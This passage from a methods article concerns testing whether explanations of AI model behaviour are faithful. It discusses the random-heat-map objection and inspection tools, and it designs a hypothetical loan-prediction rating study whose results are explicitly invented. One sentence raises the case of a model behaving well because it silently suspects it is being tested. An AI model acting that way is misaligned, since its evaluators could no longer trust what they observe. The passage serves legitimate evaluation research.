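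A large gain in prediction accuracy would show only that an explanation helps people predict behaviour on the kinds of question tested. Someone who knows that a program always adds correctly can predict its answer to any sum without knowing whether it carries digits. Even a perfectly faithful account of the program's method would produce no gain, because that person's predictions were already right.

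### What the heat map of random words defeats

A task can reward an explanation that is false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. A user who cannot answer the questions and always follows the model will also be right 70% of the time. With the heat map, the user can learn to follow the model when words are highlighted and reverse its answer when punctuation is, and so be right every time.

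The imaginary map is an extreme case, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any link between how convincing explanations are and how often the model is right will improve users' performance. Users' better decisions are therefore not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

The objection also holds against forward simulation, a prediction task in which people guess the model's answer from the question and the explanation alone. Someone who knows that the right answer is "yes" and sees highlighted punctuation can infer that the model answered "no".

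| What the person has to decide | What the random highlights reveal | Effect on the person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to follow the model's answer | Whether that answer is right | Rises |
| What the model answered to this question | Whether that answer is right | Rises if the person knows the right answer |
| What the model will answer to a changed question | Whether its original answer was right | Probably rises little |
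| Whether deleting a highlighted word will change the answer | Nothing useful | Does not rise, and may fall |

When the question changes, the rater has already seen the model's original answer, so the only new information in the map is whether that answer was right. This could still help a little, since a model that gets one question wrong may get similar ones wrong. Researchers can remove that advantage by telling every rater whether the original answer was right, whether or not they see the map.

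Raters who believe the map will do worst on questions about the highlighted words. They will predict that deleting one of these words changes the answer, and will usually be wrong because the words were chosen at random.

Other false explanations could pass some of these tests. A text that listed the model's answers to several nearby questions would make those answers easy to predict, even if it gave an invented reason for them. A better test uses questions on which the explanation and its main rival lead to different predictions. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a highlight over the water suggests that it will also label a picture of an empty lake as a boat, while a highlight over the boat suggests that it will not. The random heat map would not consistently help with such pictures.

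### Showing raters evidence about the model

Raters who see only the text cannot tell a program that carries digits from one that estimates, but they could if they were shown the intermediate numbers each program computed. Evidence of this kind raises the limit on how accurately raters can judge, because it changes when the mechanism changes. Seeing the programs' answers to other sums would not help, because the two programs give the same answer to every sum.

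Raters can sometimes judge an explanation from outputs alone when it makes a claim about behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A rater who sees both counts has a good reason to accept an explanation that attributes the mistake to the names. Without the counts, the rater can only judge whether that explanation sounds likely.

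If the researchers then asked whether renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" would prevent the mistake, they would only be testing whether the rater could read the counts. The criterion has to be an experiment whose result the rater has not seen. The researchers had also tried other names. The mistake occurred with "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, but not with neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset". A rater could predict the results for these names after seeing the result for "a" and "b".

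The evidence and the criterion should also come from separate sets of responses. If researchers used the same 30 responses for both, and those responses happened to be unusual, raters would get credit for agreeing with a chance result.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the closest available comparison of judgements with and without evidence, although their raters were again language models. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with another model and estimated the probability that a given edit to the prompt would change a given behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15.

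In some conditions, Claude could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the other model's internal activity. One tool answers questions about the activity, another describes it in words and a third lists the active features. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models studied. The results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

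The tools changed individual predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they missed the relevant information or were misleading. Their outputs usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour but did not connect them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the description-writing tool explicitly linked cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

Similar tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these behaviours stand out because they appear in the model's activity but nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the conversation, and it is hard to tell which part mattered. A study that tests raters only on models with implanted behaviours could therefore make the evidence look more useful than it would be in practice.

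The researchers did not let Claude edit the prompt or alter the model's activity, because it could then have run something close to the experiment that determined the correct answer. This restriction keeps the evidence separate from the criterion, but it also means nobody knows how well a perfect reader could have done, since some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without trying them.

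The task also stands in for harder ones. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit, but no such experiment can settle whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The result is a reason for caution about relying on these tools in cases like that. Karvonen and colleagues tested only claims about behaviour, so the tools might still help people rate explanations of a computation. For example, a tool that correctly reported an intermediate total could help someone rate an explanation of how a model added 36 and 59, even if it was useless for predicting the effect of an edit.

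There is less evidence about people. In the study of the fictional assistant Theta, participants who opened the linked sources were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who did not, but the sources were evidence about the world, not about the model. A direct test would randomly assign people to rate the same explanations with no evidence, with evidence from the model being explained, or with evidence from a different model. The last group is needed because numbers and charts can make an explanation look more credible whatever they show. Word-importance scores may have had that effect on ratings in Aziz's study.

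If ratings followed the criterion only in the group with real evidence, they would measure how well people can check an explanation against that evidence. If the evidence came from inside the model, checking it would be closer to judging the mechanism than predicting answers is. This result would not show that ratings from people who see only the text are valid.

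## A rating study designed from start to finish

The hypothetical study below, whose results are invented, tests whether trained raters can tell which of two explanations is true of a particular model.

The model reads the loan files of past borrowers and predicts whether each one defaulted or repaid. The researchers know from the lender's records which predictions are correct. Raters see a file, the prediction and two short explanations of it. For one borrower, the first explanation is that the model predicted default because of three missed payments, and the second is that it did so because the application arrived on a Friday.

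### Writing the claim

The form does not use the word "faithful" and instead states the claim in each explanation. The claim in the first explanation is that if the file had shown no missed payments, and nothing else had changed, the model's predicted probability of default would have been at least 30 percentage points lower.

Raters score each claim from 1 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true), then choose the explanation they think is true. The scores show how people use a rating scale. For the choices, guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The claim covers only what the prediction depended on, so a study of how the model combined the numbers in the file would need a different claim and a test of the model's internal workings.

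### Building the items

Each file comes in two versions, which use the same language model with different hidden instructions. Each instruction makes one factor matter and not the other. The researchers treat the model and its instruction together as the model being explained. They then change each factor in the file and record the probability of default.

| Version | Explanation cites missed payments (plausible) | Explanation cites Friday (implausible) |
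|---|---|---|
| Payments matter | Faithful: probability falls from 0.85 to 0.35 | Unfaithful: from 0.85 to 0.84 |
| Friday matters | Unfaithful: from 0.80 to 0.79 | Faithful: from 0.80 to 0.28 |

The researchers keep a file only if both versions make the same prediction, the factor that should matter lowers the probability by at least 30 points, and the other lowers it by at most 5.

They need 240 such files. In 120, one explanation is plausible and the other is not. In the other 120, raters can't use plausibility to choose, because both explanations are plausible in 60 files and neither is in the remaining 60. A separate panel decides which factors are plausible reasons to expect a default. No two files use the same pair of factors.

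Half of the predictions are correct. If true explanations mostly came with correct predictions, raters who rewarded correctness would appear to recognise faithfulness. Explanations can also make a wrong answer look better. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that explanations raised AI judges' ratings of incorrect candidates by 0.08 to 0.15 on a normalised scale.

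Explanations are either about 20 or about 40 words long, and length is unrelated to plausibility. Chen and colleagues recommend the approach of RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes every pair in three styles. A predictor using only surface features matched 54.7% of RM-Bench's labels, compared with 62.4% for RewardBench, which only limited the length of the preferred responses.

It is hard to make a text longer without changing its claim. When Chen and colleagues padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", most annotators judged that 67% of the padded sentences claimed either more or less than the originals. Filtering out such phrases reduced this share to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed too often for the padded sentences to be usable. In the loan study, the longer explanations therefore add a neutral sentence about the task, and people who don't know the study's purpose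 check that the claim is unchanged.

### Swapping the model

Every explanation appears with both versions of its file, so it is true of one and false of the other. Faithful and unfaithful explanations therefore have exactly the same length, fluency and plausibility overall. For each file, each rater sees only one version, chosen at random.

Text-only raters must score 50% on such swaps, so they serve as a negative control, a group in which the effect under study cannot occur. If they do better than chance, something is giving away the answer.

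The model's confidence could leak the answer. If the screen displayed a probability of 0.85 for one version and 0.80 for the other, raters might learn to use the difference, so the screen shows only the word "default". Discarding items can also leak the answer. Suppose the hidden instruction fails for 20 of the 120 implausible factors in the mixed pairs, and the researchers drop only those versions. The plausible explanation is then true in 120 of the remaining 220 cases, so always choosing it scores about 55%. When the instruction fails for one version of a file, the researchers should drop both.

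Researchers can use a program to check for leaks before they recruit raters. It can work like the surface-only predictors that Chen and colleagues built, but its input should include everything on the screen. The researchers then compare its results with the results for shuffled labels. Both versions of a file must go into the same set, either training or test, because a program trained on one version would tend to get the other wrong.

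### Assigning raters

The study randomly assigns 144 people to three groups of 48. The first group sees only the text. The second also sees behavioural evidence, which consists of the same version's predictions for eight other borrowers. These borrowers differ in both factors, so a rater has to work out which factor the predictions follow. The evidence could instead be the effects that Matton and colleagues calculated for each concept in a question, as long as they left out the test that decides the right answer.

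The third group gets an inspection tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. These descriptions are also explanations and may be unfaithful, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns. The tool might also repeat the hidden instruction, which would make the task easier than with an ordinary model. The researchers record how often this happens and report those cases separately.

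The same evidence accompanies both explanations, so impressive charts or technical language do not favour the true one.

All three groups get the same training, with ten practice files and the right answer after each. Raters are also told that plausible and implausible explanations are equally likely to be true. Text-only raters who believe this have no reason to prefer the plausible one, so any preference they show suggests they are judging plausibility instead of faithfulness.

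### The pilot

Before the main study, 12 people work through ten files each while thinking aloud. This pilot is meant to show which question they are answering. Suppose seven of them make comments such as "three missed payments is a real red flag". Those comments are judgements about lending, whereas a comment such as "it predicted default for the other Friday applications too" is about the model.

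The researchers could then add a line to the form saying that the model may rely on things no sensible lender would consider, and test the revised form on 12 new people. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using language models as judges, recommends including difficult cases in a pilot and reporting when and why the pilot stopped. This pilot stops when at least ten of the 12 people can restate the claim correctly in their own words. If that does not happen within three rounds, the form is not ready for a study.

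The pilot answers do not count towards the results, because thinking aloud can change people's judgements.

### How many files and raters

The smallest success rate the researchers want to detect is 60%. For an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, they need

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

independent pairs of explanations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Using 240 files leaves some room for losses.

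Twenty files with ten raters each would also produce 200 judgements, but these would not be independent, since some files are easier than others. If two judgements of the same file correlate at 0.25, the 200 judgements are worth

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.25) ≈ 62

independent ones. More raters would raise this number, but never above 20 / 0.25 = 80, which gives a power of only about 43%.

The same limit appears in other fields. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) simulated an online experiment in which the power to detect one effect stayed well below 80% with 20 or 40 items, even with 96 participants. With 90 items, about 80 participants were enough to reach 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that a common design in language research, with three workers rating 100 items, usually lacks power unless the effect is at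 least a fifth of the scale.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) seem to give the opposite advice, recommending more raters per item. But they studied judgements of safety and offensiveness, where people can reasonably disagree, and some of their measures compare the whole spread of opinion. In the loan study, an experiment determines the right answer, so adding raters to a file only gives a more precise estimate of how hard that file is.

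They also found that results look more certain than they are when the analysis ignores that the same people rate many items, and this finding does apply here. In one comparison based on 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored this and 0.045 when it accounted for it.

Each rater in the loan study judges 30 files, which gives 1,440 judgements per group and six per file. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) shows that a study can gain power by collecting only one judgement per item, but researchers need repeat judgements to measure agreement. The paper also finds that power depends on the total number of raters and on how evenly they share the work.

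With 60% of answers right, the variance of a single judgement is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose a quarter of this comes from differences between files and 3% from differences between raters. The variance of a group's success rate is then

0.06/240 + 0.0072/48 + 0.1728/1,440 = 0.00052,

which means a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The power to detect a difference of 10 points between the two evidence groups is about 87%.

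The 25% and 3% are guesses, so the researchers should replace them with estimates from a larger trial run and simulate the whole study. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, found that a formula was too optimistic for their data on word recognition. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* provides code for such simulations, including ones for two-way choices.

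A random draw picks the version each time, so the number of right answers from the text-only raters in the control group behaves like the number of heads in 1,440 coin tosses, even if all the raters prefer the same explanations. Their share of right answers should fall between 47.4% and 52.6% in 95% of studies.

### Analysis and decision rules

The main analysis is a regression, run separately for each group:

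rating = b₀ + b₁ × faithful + b₂ × plausible + b₃ × correct + b₄ × long + rater effect + file effect + factor effect + noise.

Each of the four variables is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise, so the coefficients are in points on the rating scale. For example, b₁ is how much higher an explanation scores when it is true of the model than when it is false, with everything else the same.

The rater effect accounts for some raters giving higher scores than others, and the file and factor effects account for some files and factors receiving higher scores. The effect of faithfulness can also vary between raters and between files, much as Brysbaert and Stevens let the effect they studied vary between participants and words.

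These effects matter because the researchers want to draw conclusions about files they did not use. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that an analysis that ignores variation between items has a false positive rate that rises as researchers add participants, up to 100%.

The researchers publish their decision rules before collecting data. If the text-only success rate falls outside 47.4% to 52.6%, they look for a leak before interpreting the other groups. Otherwise, they apply these rules to each evidence group:

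| Coefficient | Supports validity | Defeats validity |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (b₁) | The whole 95% interval is above 1 point | The whole interval is below 1 point |
| Plausible (b₂) | Reliably smaller than b₁ | Reliably larger than b₁ |
| Correct (b₃) and long (b₄) | Both intervals lie between −0.3 and 0.3 | Neither defeats validity alone, but a larger effect rules out comparisons across that feature |

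Both of the first two conditions must hold to support validity, and failing either one rules it out. Any other result is inconclusive. If b₄ were 0.6, for example, the ratings could still be useful for comparing explanations of similar length.

The 1-point threshold depends on how the ratings will be used. It corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between one person's ratings and faithfulness, which may be enough to compare two explanation methods over hundreds of cases but not to rely on a single explanation. A success rate of 60% would be weaker evidence because it corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2 between choices and the truth. The study is large enough to detect a correlation that small, but this would not show that the ratings are valid.

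Writing down the rules before collecting data makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Sunkavalli did this with the hypotheses for the essay-scoring study, and reported two that failed as prominently as those that succeeded. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions about human evaluation to settle in advance, including the study's statistical power, how raters are trained and what they see.

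### Two possible results

In the first set of invented results, agreement is the intraclass correlation for a single rater. The last four columns give the regression coefficients, with the 95% interval for faithfulness in brackets.

| Group | Agreement | Right choices | Faithful | Plausible | Correct | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.81 | 50% | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
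| Behavioural evidence | 0.80 | 52% | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Inspection tool | 0.78 | 51% | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Raters agree closely in every group, but their ratings are not a valid measure of faithfulness. Plausible explanations score more than two points higher than implausible ones, while whether an explanation is true of the model has almost no effect on its score. In the behavioural-evidence group, the correlation between one person's ratings and faithfulness is about 0.04.

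The evidence did not help these raters, but the table does not show why. They may have ignored it or failed to understand it. In a short follow-up, researchers could ask them which factor the eight other predictions seemed to depend on. If most answered correctly, they understood the evidence but didn't use it in their ratings.

The second set of results is more encouraging:

| Group | Agreement | Right choices | Faithful | Plausible | Correct | Long |
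|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.75 | 50% | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Behavioural evidence | 0.48 | 82% | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.6) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Inspection tool | 0.59 | 57% | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In this study, the raters with behavioural evidence agreed with each other least, but only their ratings are valid. They had to interpret eight predictions, and some did this better than others. The text-only raters agreed more because they all relied on plausibility. A single rater's ratings in the behavioural group correlate with faithfulness at about 0.6.

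The inspection tool also helped a little, since 57% is reliably better than chance. But raters who used it still responded much more to plausibility than to faithfulness, so their ratings fail both rules. A paper that reported only the test against 50% could present this result as a success.

### What to report

Published studies often omit details that readers need to judge such results. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers included information on rater recruitment for about 90% of the tasks but on training for only 19%, and the researchers had released the guidelines for only 34%. Studies that evaluated models' outputs gave less detail than those that created datasets.

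The most important detail to report about faithfulness ratings is what raters saw. The researchers should publish an example of each group's screen in the loan study, the training material and the exact claims. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a standard form for recording such details. It also covers texts written by people in place of a system's outputs, so it suits the scripted explanations here. The datasheet can't show whether the ratings measure the right property, so the researchers should also explain why they chose the claim. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an audit of human evaluations of long texts, checks whether papers justify their choice of qualities to rate.

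The researchers should report the level of agreement measured before raters discuss their ratings. In the loan study, raters never confer, so each group has only one agreement figure. The researchers should report it alongside the mix of plausible and implausible items, which affects how high agreement can be.

The study should also break down its success rates, because an average can hide a consistent kind of mistake. Zhu found that a language-model judge wrongly marked 10.4% of the points missing from an answer as present, but only 0.1% of the points present as missing. In the behavioural group above, raters might be right 90% of the time when the true explanation is the plausible one of a mixed pair, but 73% of the time when it is the implausible one. They would then miss many of the strange mechanisms that developers most need to know about.

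The criterion can be wrong too, since tests of faithfulness are only proxies, as Sun notes. The researchers should therefore test each file in a second way, for example by deleting the line about missed payments instead of changing it to "none". Suppose the two tests disagree about which explanation is true for 9.5% of files. If their errors are independent and equally common, each is wrong about 5% of the time, because 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The success rate of 82% would then correspond to a true rate of about

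(0.82 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 86%.

This correction misses errors that both tests share. If another line in the file mentions a debt collector, for example, the model may still infer that payments were missed.

If the researchers add language models as raters, they need to report the exact version, prompt and settings. Chehbouni and colleagues offer 45 questions for such studies, including whether anyone should be evaluating the concept at all. Models can also change or become unavailable during a study. Sunkavalli had each model judge rescore the same 12 essays at intervals, and the provider withdrew one of the judges partway through.

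The loan study's explanations are short and scripted, and each cites one factor. A model's own explanation may cite several factors, leave one out or contain traces of how the model worked, so raters could do better or worse on it. To find out, each rater could finish by judging whether one stated claim is true in each of five explanations that an unedited model wrote about its own predictions. With 60 such explanations, the success rate for each group would be uncertain by about 8 or 9 percentage points either way. If the behavioural group scored 82% on the scripted explanations but 65% on these, the 65% would be the better guide to ordinary use, at least for models that predict loan defaults.
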